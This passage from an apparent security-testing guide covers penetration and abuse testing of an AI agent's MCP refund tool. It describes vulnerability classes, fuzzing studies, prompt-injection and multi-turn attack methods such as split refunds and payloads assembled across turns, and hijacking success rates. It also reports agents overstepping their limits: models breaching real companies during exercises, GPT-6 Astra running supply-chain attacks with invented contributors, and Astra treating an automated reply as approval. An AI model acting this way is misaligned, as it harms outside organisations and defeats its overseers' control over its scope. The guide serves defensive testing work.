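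The tester maps every route to the tool. An MCP server's reply to `tools/list` is a useful start, but it covers only what the server offers to agents. An old version of the server may still be running, or a staff web page may issue refunds through the same payment account. Any route missing from the data-flow diagram is already a finding, since it may bypass the £200 limit.

**Finding weaknesses.** The tester reads the code and configuration, runs scanners, and sends requests that are malformed, out of order or made under the wrong identity. Some owners withhold the code to simulate an attack by an outsider. An organisation testing its own tool has little reason to do this, because the tester would spend paid days rediscovering what the developers already know.

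A tester confirms a suspected weakness by producing the forbidden result, and the smallest demonstration is enough. For example, the tester can show that customer addresses are exposed by retrieving one invented customer's address, without touching real records. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, confirmed a database flaw on a live server by comparing the sizes of its replies, and kept no data.

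**Tracing how far access extends.** The tester then works out what else an intruder could reach from the same position, such as other customers' records, other tools or other servers that accept the same credential. The tester can often learn this from the credential's permissions, without intruding further.

For each finding, the penetration test report gives the claim the finding disproves, the steps to reproduce it, the worst plausible loss and a suggested repair. The report should also list the attacks that failed and what the tester could not reach, or readers will assume that anything not mentioned was tested and found secure.

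To retest a repair, the tester repeats the original steps and then tries variations, because developers often block the one example in the report and leave the weakness in place. For example, *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) attributes one flaw in a file-handling server to incomplete clean-up of file paths. The sound repair was to work out the file's true location before checking that it lay inside the permitted folder.

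### The refund tool's shared credential

Authentication establishes who is calling the refund tool, but the server must also check separately for each order what that caller is authorised to do.

To test this, the tester puts two invented customers in the test database, Asha with order 2001 and Ben with order 2002. Acting as Asha, the tester asks the lookup service for order 2001 and gets it, as intended, then asks for order 2002. In the shop's original design, the service returns Ben's name, address and purchases, because it checks only the shared credential, which is valid for every order. Security engineers call this broken object-level authorisation, or an insecure direct object reference.

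That test did not involve a model. A better model or a stricter prompt might make the agent less likely to request Ben's order, but the service would still return it to anyone who did, so the defect can only be fixed in the service.

The repair proposed in the threat model was for code to attach the customer's verified identity to each call and for the tools to check who owns the order. The tester can lay out the repaired design as a grid in which every cell has one right answer:

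| Caller | Look up or refund order 2001 (Asha's) | Look up or refund order 2002 (Ben's) |
|---|---|---|
| No credential | Refuse | Refuse |
| Shared credential, no customer identity | Refuse | Refuse |
| Shared credential, Asha's verified identity | Allow, within policy | Refuse |
| Shared credential, Ben's customer number typed in by the tester | Refuse | Refuse |

Functional tests tend to cover only the one cell where the request is allowed. The last row tests for a common incomplete fix, in which the application sends the customer number as ordinary text and the server accepts it without verification. Anyone who steals the shared credential can then name any customer. A short-lived token signed by the login system and verified by the refund server would prevent this, because an intruder can't produce the signature.

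The tester needs to run most cells only once, because ordinary code decides the result. Timing can change some results, so the tester also sends some requests simultaneously. Suppose the day's automatic refunds total £19,850, the daily limit is £20,000, and two requests for £150 arrive together. If the server checks both against the old total before recording either, it approves both, and the shop pays out £20,150.

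The original defect may well do more harm by exposing addresses than by losing money, although the tool's purpose is to pay refunds. Refunds go back to the card that paid, and the daily cap limits automatic refunds to £20,000 if the server enforces it. The design does not limit lookups, and the shop's order numbers run in sequence, so an intruder making one lookup a second could read 86,400 orders in a day.

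### What else testers examine

Testers should check that the server rejects requests with no credential, and also credentials that have expired, that the shop has revoked, or that belong to another service. These checks matter more for a remote server. Padilla explains that a local MCP server starts as a program on the user's own machine and outsiders can't reach it over the network, whereas a remote one is a web service that anyone can call unless the developer adds access controls. The protocol treats OAuth, the usual standard for granting such access, as optional.

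Argument handling produces most of the weaknesses that researchers have catalogued in tool servers. They fall into a few classes:

- In path traversal, a file name leads the tool outside the folder it should stay in.
- In command or SQL injection, the tool pastes an argument into a system command or database query, and part of the argument runs as an instruction.
- In server-side request forgery (SSRF), the caller supplies a web address and the server fetches it, which may give the caller access to internal systems that only the server can reach.
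- In log injection, an argument forges or corrupts entries in the log.
- In reflected output, the tool returns hostile text without neutralising it, and whatever reads the result may act on it.

`issue_refund` takes only an order number and an amount, which leaves little room for most of these. The order lookup needs more attention if it accepts free text, such as a customer's description of what they bought. Developers prevent most injection by passing arguments to a library function as data instead of building a command from them.

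The tester then searches the code, its version history, the configuration and the logs for the service credential, and triggers errors to see whether the messages reveal it. Error messages matter more here than in ordinary software because they may go back to the model as tool results, and the agent might repeat them in an email. The tester also checks how long the credential lasts and what else it gives access to.

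The tester checks which systems the refund server can contact. It needs the order database and the payment service. If it can also reach the payroll system, an attacker could use a flaw in the refund tool to get into payroll. Restricting outgoing connections limits what an attacker can reach through an SSRF flaw, though it doesn't remove the flaw.

Finally, testers examine the supply chain: who can publish a new version of the server, whether the shop installs updates without review, and who can alter a tool's description. The agent's side of the connection can also have vulnerabilities. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* includes a case in which a client let a link install a new server without adequate confirmation from the user.

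### How common the weaknesses are

Ananto and colleagues verified 253 bugs affecting 343 tools on 118 MCP servers by running the servers and sending them hostile inputs. Their program, ToFu, is a fuzzer, meaning it sends software a stream of automatically varied inputs. Most fuzzers detect bugs by checking for crashes, which doesn't work well for tools because a tool can read a forbidden file and return its contents without crashing.

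ToFu instead derives the expected behaviour from the tool's description. If the description says that an argument is a file within the workspace, ToFu tries paths that lead outside it. Where it can observe the program running, it also records which files the program opens. It has 74 such checks. A language model helps choose the relevant ones and write the first inputs, but fixed rules determine whether a result is a violation.

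The sample began with 13,875 entries in a public catalogue. The researchers kept only Python and JavaScript projects on GitHub with at least ten stars and removed duplicates, which left 1,847. Of these, 1,404 offered at least one tool, and 482 could be installed and could list their tools. Only 273 completed a call successfully, and the study used these as its denominator.

The fuzzer reported 508 candidates. The researchers then reproduced the bugs and read the code to learn what each server was for, so that they wouldn't count intended behaviour, such as a script runner running scripts, as a bug. They rejected 103 candidates as harmless and merged 152 duplicates, leaving 253.

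The tests found at least one verified bug in 43% of the servers. This is serious, but it doesn't mean attackers could take over 43% of MCP servers. Of the 253 bugs, 115 were reflected output and 58 were log injection, which are usually less dangerous than the rest. Another 64 were path traversal, seven were SSRF, five leaked data, three allowed command injection and one left a temporary file behind.

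The sample also leaves out much that matters for a refund tool. Most servers that need an account with an outside service failed to run or got only a superficial test. On one server for Google's office software, only one tool worked, because the test machine had no Google account. None of ToFu's seven bug classes covers access to another user's records, which a fuzzer can't judge without knowing who owns each record. A tool that gives Ben's address to Asha could therefore pass every ToFu check.

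In July 2026 Padilla, an independent researcher, confirmed 640 servers already live on the internet, tested 414 and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities, including SQL injection and SSRF. Of the tested servers, 91.8% lacked OAuth. Some of those may use another form of authentication or serve public data on purpose, so the figure is an upper limit on the share left unprotected by mistake. Of the servers he confirmed in one round of measurement, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. Many were probably experiments, and a company's payment server may be better maintained.

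Collections of published vulnerabilities are more alarming. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* found that most entries in its dataset were severe and that failures to validate input were the most common kind. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected 53 vulnerabilities from 45 servers. These collections are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does, because people are more likely to report severe flaws than trivial ones, and to find the kinds they have scanners for.

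### The dispute over locally launched servers

When an MCP server runs locally, the agent's software starts it with a command from a configuration setting. The two programs then exchange messages through standard input and output, so this mode is called STDIO. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in 2026, called this arrangement a critical flaw in MCP's official software kits. The kits run whatever command the setting contains, even if no MCP server starts.

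OX, a company that sells security software, found products in which unauthorised people could change that setting, for example through a web page that required no login. It says it ran commands on six live commercial platforms, and it lists ten vulnerability reports rated high or critical. It estimated that up to 200,000 instances were vulnerable.

Anthropic, which created MCP, declined to change the design. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, the company said the behaviour was expected and not a valid vulnerability, because the user must approve the change to the configuration file. It later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO and to make developers responsible for securing their code. ARMO, another security vendor, accepted that the research was real but said that code editors and package installers have run commands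 from configuration files for years.

Anthropic and ARMO are right that starting a local program means running a command, so the kit has to execute something. The argument that the user approves the command is weaker, because it fits a developer who edits a file on their own laptop but not a web product where a stranger fills in the setting and the machine's owner never sees it. OX also reports that an attack on Windsurf, a code editor, needed no action by the user.

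OX wants the kits to accept only commands from an approved list, which would protect many careless developers at once. This would not be a complete fix, because one entry in OX's own table describes an attacker getting past such a list. The figure of 200,000 is an estimate of exposure, and OX demonstrated the problem on only six platforms.

The tester should find out who can write the launch command, but doesn't have to settle who is to blame. Anyone who can write the command can run programs with the agent's permissions. At the shop, only a few named engineers should be able to write it. If a support manager can add a server through a settings page, the tester has found a path to the refund credential.

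### Scanners, code audits and running tests

Code scanners are the easiest place to start. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents one built for agents. It traces untrusted text through a tool's code to dangerous operations, and looks for exposed credentials and excessive permissions in MCP configuration files. On a benchmark of 42 known flaws, it found 40 and raised six false alarms. Two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 with no false alarms. Agent Audit scanned 22,000 lines of code in under a second, which is fast enough to run on every change.

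But the same team wrote Agent Audit and the benchmark, and about a quarter of the flaws were in MCP configurations, for which Semgrep had no rules. Agent Audit tracks data only within a single function and has limited coverage of languages other than Python. If the refund code checks the order number in one function and uses it in another, the scanner may miss the connection.

*AgentLens*, a security auditor unrelated to the coding benchmark of the same name mentioned earlier, reads an agent's code and builds a graph of its components, their weaknesses and the safeguards between them. It uses the graph to find paths by which outside input could reach a dangerous operation. It then tries each path on the running agent, over several turns of conversation if necessary, and counts a vulnerability only if the harmful result occurs. On five widely used coding agents, it tested 70 paths and confirmed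 44 vulnerabilities, taking about 40 minutes per agent.

Its developers compared it with Agent Audit and with AgentFuzz, a fuzzer for agents, on two open-source products. People inspected the findings of all three systems by hand:

| System | Method | Confirmed in Langflow | Confirmed in Aider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | Reads the code | 0 | 3 |
| AgentFuzz | Runs the agent with single prompts | 3 | 0 |
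| *AgentLens* | Reads the code, then runs multi-turn tests | 11 | 8 |

Agent Audit scored 40 out of 42 on its own benchmark but zero in Langflow, so a scanner's benchmark score may poorly predict how it performs on another product. Its errors included reporting dummy keys in test files as leaked credentials. AgentFuzz generated 30 starting messages for Aider, and none reached a dangerous operation.

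This comparison also favours the system whose developers ran it, and "vulnerability" has a broad meaning here. At least half of the twelve flaws that now have public identifiers depend on hostile text in a project's files or a tool's reply steering the model. These flaws are closer to the problems abuse testing looks for than to a defect such as the refund tool's missing ownership check.

Ananto and colleagues ran five other analysers on their 273 servers, and 198 were flagged by at least one of them. The methods often disagreed because they measured different things. CodeQL, which searches code for suspicious patterns, raised 59 alerts on the Google server where ToFu found nothing. Many of CodeQL's alerts concerned matters such as sensitive names in logs. ToFu's lack of findings was also weak evidence, because it could barely run that server. Until someone has checked the alerts, their number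 is almost no guide to how secure a tool is.

Scanners are even weaker against servers built to do harm. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested the scanner mcp-scan on 120 generated malicious servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack. It flagged four, all with malicious text in their tool descriptions. Scanners may have improved since, but a clean scan is still a poor reason to trust a server from an unknown publisher.

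Human testers contribute knowledge of what the tool is for. VIPER-MCP, one of the systems that Ananto and colleagues tried, reported exploits in four tools whose stated purpose was to run the caller's code. Those tools were working as intended, and whether an agent should have them is a question for threat modelling. Returning Ben's order also looks like a normal, successful lookup unless the tester knows that Asha is asking. None of these studies had human testers work on the same targets as the automated systems, so they don't show which performs better. For the refund tool, it makes sense to run a scanner on every change, fuzz the server before each release, and have a person design the grid of identities and orders, which software can then test every night.

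### What AI-driven testers add and miss

AI models can now do much of a penetration tester's routine work, but their results depend heavily on the system built around them. *AgentLens* found 15 of 20 known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with no false alarms. Its underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6, made three attempts alone and found two vulnerabilities in two of them and none in the other. The model's poor results alone also make it unlikely that the full system was just recalling published reports from the training data.

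An AI tester can also examine code that won't run. Ananto and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged seven tools as suspicious based on their code, on a content-management server where only one of 123 tools ever succeeded. ToFu couldn't check the seven because the server needed a login that the researchers didn't have. A person with a working test account could investigate such flags.

In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) draw on a platform they built to describe what goes wrong in longer tests. In one case, an AI tester finished a scan and wrote a report that contradicted its own evidence and described files it had never opened. It had run out of context, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once, and had lost the early findings without showing an error.

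One calculation assumes that the model running the tests has room for 200,000 tokens (the units of text it reads), that instructions take up 12,000, and that each phase of testing adds 28,000. With these assumed sizes, which are not measurements, the record of the first phase drops out by the seventh. If each phase passes on a summary of 1,500 tokens instead, about 125 summaries fit. The remedy takes little effort. The tester should save raw evidence outside the conversation, and a person should check every finding in the report against it.

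Repeated runs also find different bugs. Ananto and colleagues ran ToFu three times with the same recorded model output, so that only the fuzzer's own choices varied. The runs reported 436, 428 and 427 unverified bugs, but only 342 appeared in all three. If a team tests a fix by running the search again, the search may miss the bug by chance even though the fix failed, so the team should replay the exact request that revealed the bug.

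Some flaws appear only over a sequence of calls. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which one tool stores data and another later uses it as input. The refund agent has such a route, since order lookup returns a delivery note that a customer typed months ago. ToFu would not follow this route because it tests one tool at a time, but a person or an AI tester with the data-flow diagram could.

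Scope needs particular care with an AI tester. Noumi and colleagues argue that a prompt instruction, such as a shop telling the tester not to touch its payment company, can't enforce anything because it doesn't filter what the system executes. Content that the tester reads may even cause it to ignore the instruction. Noumi and colleagues instead put ordinary code between the model and its tools to check every target against the authorised list before a request goes out.

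### Keeping a test away from real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models, running without such a barrier, had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security exercises. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

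An outside partner, Irregular, ran the environment for the exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew this until Anthropic's additional monitoring revealed it. Both companies had relied on a description of the test environment that a simple connection test would have disproved. The earliest case dated from April, so the error lasted about three months.

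A second assumption concerned the fictional target's name, which in one exercise matched a real company's internet domain. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. Testers therefore can't rely on outsiders to tell them when a test has reached real systems.

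*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair with respect to the network, since the models had received false information. But Opus 4.7 carried on after judging that its target was probably real, in some cases reasoning that the company must still be part of the exercise. A third model scanned about 9,000 outside targets and broke into one application, then stopped when it concluded that the system was real. A test can't depend on the model deciding to stop.

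For the refund tool, the tester should work on a separate copy of the system that contains only invented customers and uses the payment company's test mode. The copy needs protection from both the tools and the tester. While Ananto and colleagues were fuzzing, one server deleted files outside its workspace, another closed terminal sessions it didn't own, and a third started processes without limit. They ran each fuzzer in a sandbox, a restricted area with no permission to change the rest of the machine.

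The test credentials should be disposable. The shop creates them for the test, gives them access only to the copy and revokes them afterwards, so a key left in a log or transcript is useless. Before starting, the tester tries the test credential on the production server to confirm that the server refuses it. The authorisation needs to list this check separately because it touches a live system.

Network limits also need testing. The environment should block all outgoing connections except those on a short list, such as the connection to the AI model's provider. Someone should then try to reach a harmless outside address from every machine in the test, and try again after each configuration change. If an outside firm runs the environment, the contract should name who runs this check. Invented companies should have domain names ending in, for example, `.test` or `.example`, which are reserved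 and can't belong to a real business.

Finally, the team agrees on stop rules before the test begins. The refund test should stop if the copy returns a customer record that the team didn't make up, if any request goes to an address that isn't on the list, or if a payment appears in the real account. Wherever it can, code outside the model should enforce these rules by cutting the connection and revoking the credentials, then alert the person named in the authorisation. The tester keeps the logs, and nobody restarts the test until the team knows how the event was possible.

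## Abuse testing of tools that work as built

After the shop fixes the defects found in the penetration test, the refund server rejects unauthorised callers and pays out only on the verified customer's own orders. That customer can still write an email that persuades the agent to refund goods the policy excludes. The agent then calls `issue_refund` with a valid credential, on the right order, for less than £200, and the server pays, so the shop loses money even though every component has met its specification.

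In abuse testing, the tester tries to get a harmful result from a tool that works as built, either by steering the agent or by using permitted actions for a wrong purpose. The cause is often the model's judgement or a missing rule rather than faulty code, whereas most penetration test findings lead to a defect that a developer can fix.

Some attacks need both a software defect and a misled agent. In July 2025, specialists from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI to attack ChatGPT Agent. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they found two software vulnerabilities that they at first thought the product's other protections made unexploitable. They then combined the vulnerabilities with an attack on the agent's judgement, and the combined attack worked about half the time. Penetration testers and abuse testers should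 therefore see each other's findings, including those that look harmless.

### Abuse cases

Software engineers had a method for describing such harms long before AI agents. A use case describes how someone uses a system to get a result they want, for example how a customer returns a kettle. In 1999, John McDermott and Chris Fox proposed the abuse case, which describes a complete interaction that ends in harm to the system or to someone with a stake in it. Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl developed the similar misuse case soon afterwards. They drew misuse cases on the same diagram as use cases, with links showing what each misuse case threatens and what would reduce the threat.

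Both ideas came from requirements engineering, the work of deciding what a system must do, where engineers used them to find missing requirements before anyone wrote code. For the refund tool, one abuse case might be: "A customer obtains more than £200 on one order without staff approval, by asking for several smaller refunds." The threat model supplies cases like this one, and the abuse tester tries them on the working agent. The tester measures how often each case succeeds, because the agent may agree on some runs and refuse on others.

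### Users, third parties and the agent itself

A harmful refund can start with a malicious user, a third party whose content the agent reads, or the agent alone. These three sources need separate tests because they call for different defences.

A dishonest customer misuses the agent by asking it for something they aren't owed. Their email may contain only a false story about a broken kettle, so a filter that looks for hidden instructions won't detect it. A third party hijacks the agent through indirect prompt injection, for example by planting instructions in a delivery note or an attachment. The customer may be honest in this case, and a filter can look for the planted instructions. In overreach, the agent exceeds its task although nobody is attacking it. For example, it might pay a refund in parts to finish the job when the approval queue is slow. Only limits on the agent's actions can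 help here, because there is no hostile message to filter.

A model can resist attacks from one source far better than attacks from another. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the developer's instructions. The two sets of attacks may not have been equally difficult, and neither covers a customer who lies without trying to override any instructions.

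### Building a test for split refunds

The refund tool's £200 approval limit is a good subject for an abuse test because requests can stay within it and still defeat its purpose. Suppose Asha, an invented customer in the test database, has bought a £600 laptop as order 2003. A single £600 refund would need staff approval, but three £200 refunds would go through without it and use only 3% of the £20,000 daily cap.

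The tester first defines the forbidden outcome in a form that a program can check: the payment records show more than £200 refunded on order 2003, and the approval log has no matching entry. In writing this down, the tester finds a question that the shop's specification doesn't answer. If another order contains a faulty £150 coat and a faulty £120 lamp, may the agent refund both without approval? Only the shop can decide this. Suppose it applies the limit to the whole order.

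Next, the tester sets up the isolated copy of the system so that every run begins with the same order, no earlier refunds, an empty conversation and a working approval queue. Without a full reset, a refund or a remembered message from one run could affect the next.

The tester then chooses the channel through which the problem reaches the agent. One forbidden outcome can serve for all three sources:

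| Source | What the agent meets | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest customer | Several emails over a week, each giving a different reason for a partial refund on the same laptop | Treat them as one claim and pass it to staff |
| Third party | An honest request for £600, and a delivery note with a false policy about paying large refunds in parts | Ignore the note and pass the claim to staff |
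| No attacker | An honest, urgent request for £600, and an approval queue that has not answered for three days | Tell the customer about the delay and wait |

The tester repeats each case many times and calculates the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. For the case without an attacker, the tester instead calculates the share of runs that end in the forbidden outcome.

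Testers have to judge the result of an abuse test from the payment records and the approval log, not from the agent's replies, which an attacker can make misleading. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public competition in which a successful attack had to cause the harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply.

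Recording blocked attempts separately helps. If the agent requests a third refund and the server refuses it, the shop loses nothing, but the model has still failed. The tester also needs legitimate requests, such as a £35 refund for a cracked kettle, because an agent that refuses every refund would get a perfect security score.

Suppose the several-emails version succeeds in 12 of 300 runs. That 4% success rate, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 7%, contradicts the threat model's claim that fewer than 1 in 100 prepared attacks succeed. The fix should go in the refund server, which can add up all refunds on an order and hold any that would take the total above £200. The tester then replays the original emails and tries variations, such as a claim spread over two orders or two accounts. Some variations may need another rule, and some may be indistinguishable from honest shopping.

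### How often hijacking succeeds

Public measurements give a rough idea of how well current models resist hijacking, but the results depend heavily on who wrote the attacks. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, shows this most clearly. CAISI used AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich with simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tools. In each scenario, an agent working on a legitimate task comes across data containing an instruction to perform a harmful one. The hijack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task.

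The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the most resistant models. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then wrote new attacks specifically for that model. To avoid simply tailoring them to the test cases, they developed the attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and measured them on tasks they had set aside. The success rate rose to 81%, and the new attacks also worked in the travel, messaging and banking settings. Developers have since replaced that model, so the 81% figure is weak evidence about today's agents. But the model was the same in both measurements, and anyone who had relied on the 11% figure would have badly underestimated the danger.

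CAISI also examined the results for each task. The average success rate across five harmful tasks was 57%, but some tasks succeeded far more often than others, and the consequences ranged from an innocuous email to a malicious program running on the user's computer. The shop should likewise report a disclosed address separately from a £20 overpayment.

When CAISI tried each attack 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had the same independent 57% chance of success, almost every attack would have succeeded at least once in 25 tries. The agent therefore resisted some attacks consistently, while others needed only a few more tries to succeed, and testers can't distinguish the two groups if they try each attack only once.

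Competitions bring in more attackers than any one team can employ. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the competition that He and Zharmagambetov describe. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models, and every model failed at least once. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the attempts were spread evenly, even 0.5% would mean about 100 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5.

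CAISI also found that attacks that beat the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A team with little time should therefore start with attacks that have worked against robust models. It could begin with the scenarios, judging system and small sample of attacks that Gray Swan has published. The company keeps updating the contest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. It also describes a three-week bounty for attacks on production agents, where participants contend with both the model and the software around it.

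Developers now use system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests, to report results from Gray Swan's attacks. The test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses 1,810 attacks from the contest's early 2026 rounds to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's figures for its own models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* covers a public tracker that Gray Swan launched in December 2026.

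| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | iAfrica |

The rows come from different reports, which may have tested different attacks and safeguards, so small gaps mean little. Those differences can't explain a gap as large as the one between 2% and 94%. A shop that chooses its model carelessly could make every hijacking attempt far more likely to succeed.

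These figures probably understate what a determined attacker could do. People wrote the attacks in OpenAI's test months before Astra's release, so the attacks are unlikely to target its particular weaknesses. In OpenAI's internal test, only 0.21% of indirect attacks succeeded, but OpenAI generated them with GPT-Red, an automated attacker whose attacks it also used to train Astra. At that rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, compared with 8.5% for Gray Swan's attacks. The scenarios differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is what one would expect if a model best resists attacks like those it was trained on.

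The Decoder also reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when Anthropic's software scanned incoming content and blocked dangerous actions. Without those safeguards, the attack success rate was 3.7%. Testing the model alone would have missed most of the software's benefit, so the shop should test the complete refund agent.

### Attacks over several turns

Real attackers seldom stop after one refusal. Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker could respond to each answer, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate rose from about 18% on single prompts to 73% in conversations. Anthropic's Claude models went from low single digits to between 11% and 16%. Amazon's Nova models did better in conversations than on single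 prompts, so a team can't estimate one rate from the other. Cisco measured harmful answers in chat, not tool calls, so the exact rates are a poor guide to abuse of a refund tool.

Ma, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ASEval*, tested longer attacks on OpenClaw, an agent that has real tools and can run commands, edit files and keep a memory between sessions. Each test case contains a set of files, a script of user messages, a plan for inserting hostile content and a target harm. A language model first writes a harmless task lasting several turns. After checking that the task runs, the system inserts the attack into one or more turns, files or tool results.

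The insertion can use older methods, such as telling the model to disregard its instructions, or exploit features that only agents have. One newer method spreads a harmful program across several turns. The agent adds a harmless-looking piece to a file each turn, then runs the finished file, so a filter that checks one message at a time never checks the whole program. Other new methods place the hostile text in a document the agent will consult later, or make a harmful action look like a normal part of the job.

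Ma and colleagues built 2,254 cases in this way and ran them with 11 models. On average, the older methods triggered the target harm in 22.9% of cases and the newer ones in 47.4%. The system judged each case from the full record of messages, tool calls and results. Its verdicts agreed with human annotators at an F1 score of 93.2%, a measure that counts both missed harms and false alarms. That is accurate enough to compare methods but not to confirm a failure rate below 1%, because the system's errors could outnumber the real failures. The refund test avoids this problem by adding up payments.

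The split refund closely resembles the program assembled in pieces. Each email contains a request the agent is allowed to grant, and only the total causes harm. A tester who sends one email per run would never find this problem.

### Overreach without an attacker

To test for overreach, testers give the agent an honest task, put an obstacle in its way and leave a forbidden shortcut open. OpenAI did this for Astra in simulated workplace software, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking records and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. Some runs included a confirmation policy, an instruction telling the model when to ask the user before acting. The table gives the rates of unauthorised transactions:

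| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

OpenAI made these tasks difficult on purpose, so a shop should expect lower rates in ordinary work, but the results still show how much an instruction can help. The instruction removed about four-fifths of Sol's unauthorised transactions but only about a third of Astra's. The shop should therefore tell its agent to wait for approval and also have the server refuse payment until an approval exists.

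On 28 September 2026, the UK's AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that other people will install. AISI gave the models a cybersecurity exercise, and some of them attacked software outside its scope, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

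Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra proposed an attack on a target outside the exercise after receiving a summary of earlier failed attempts. It wrote malicious code, invented several contributors, submitted harmless improvements to gain trust and posted supportive comments under other names. The simulated reviewer then accepted the code.

The tests ran in a simulation without internet access, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity. The 29.2% rate therefore measures the model's own tendency in a tempting situation, and an ordinary customer would use Astra with more protection. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

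Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The refund agent could make the same mistake if the approval queue sends an automatic acknowledgement. The server should accept only approval records that staff have created, whatever the agent concludes from a message.

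AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation. A model that suspects it is in a simulation may act more recklessly because it believes nobody can be hurt, or more carefully because it believes someone is watching. This problem may be growing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on a later system card, notes that OpenAI saw more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

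An earlier accident makes the simulated attacks harder to dismiss. AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its classifiers off, took two. In the most serious case, an agent used invented identities to press a project's maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Astra was not among the models involved, so the accident confirms that agents can behave this way but doesn't show how often Astra does.

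OpenAI's own test had ranked the models in the opposite order. It gave them extremely difficult hacking exercises and placed an easier target in the surrounding test software, where they were not supposed to look. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on that software in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI warned that Astra's result came from two planted services and was limited evidence about other situations. AISI's result shows that the warning was justified. An agent may avoid one shortcut but take another, so the shop needs to test the shortcuts that its own refund process leaves open.

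Overreach is also common enough in testing to need a clear definition. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI counts it as cheating when a model takes an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to reach its goal. Every model AISI tested tried this at least sometimes in cybersecurity evaluations. Testers can apply this definition only if someone has already written down the scope, which for the refund agent means the policy on who may approve what.

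### What a low success rate proves

An attack with a low success rate can still be likely to succeed if the attacker repeats it many times. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 63% after 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and 95% after 300.

A few hundred clean runs don't rule out abuse by someone who can try many times. After 300 runs without a harmful refund, the team can be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule from functional testing, that the rate of harmful refunds is below about 1%. But at a rate just under 1%, a fraudster who made 100 independent attempts would still have a better than even chance of getting at least one. To be 95% confident that this chance is no more than 5%, the team would need about 5,800 clean runs.

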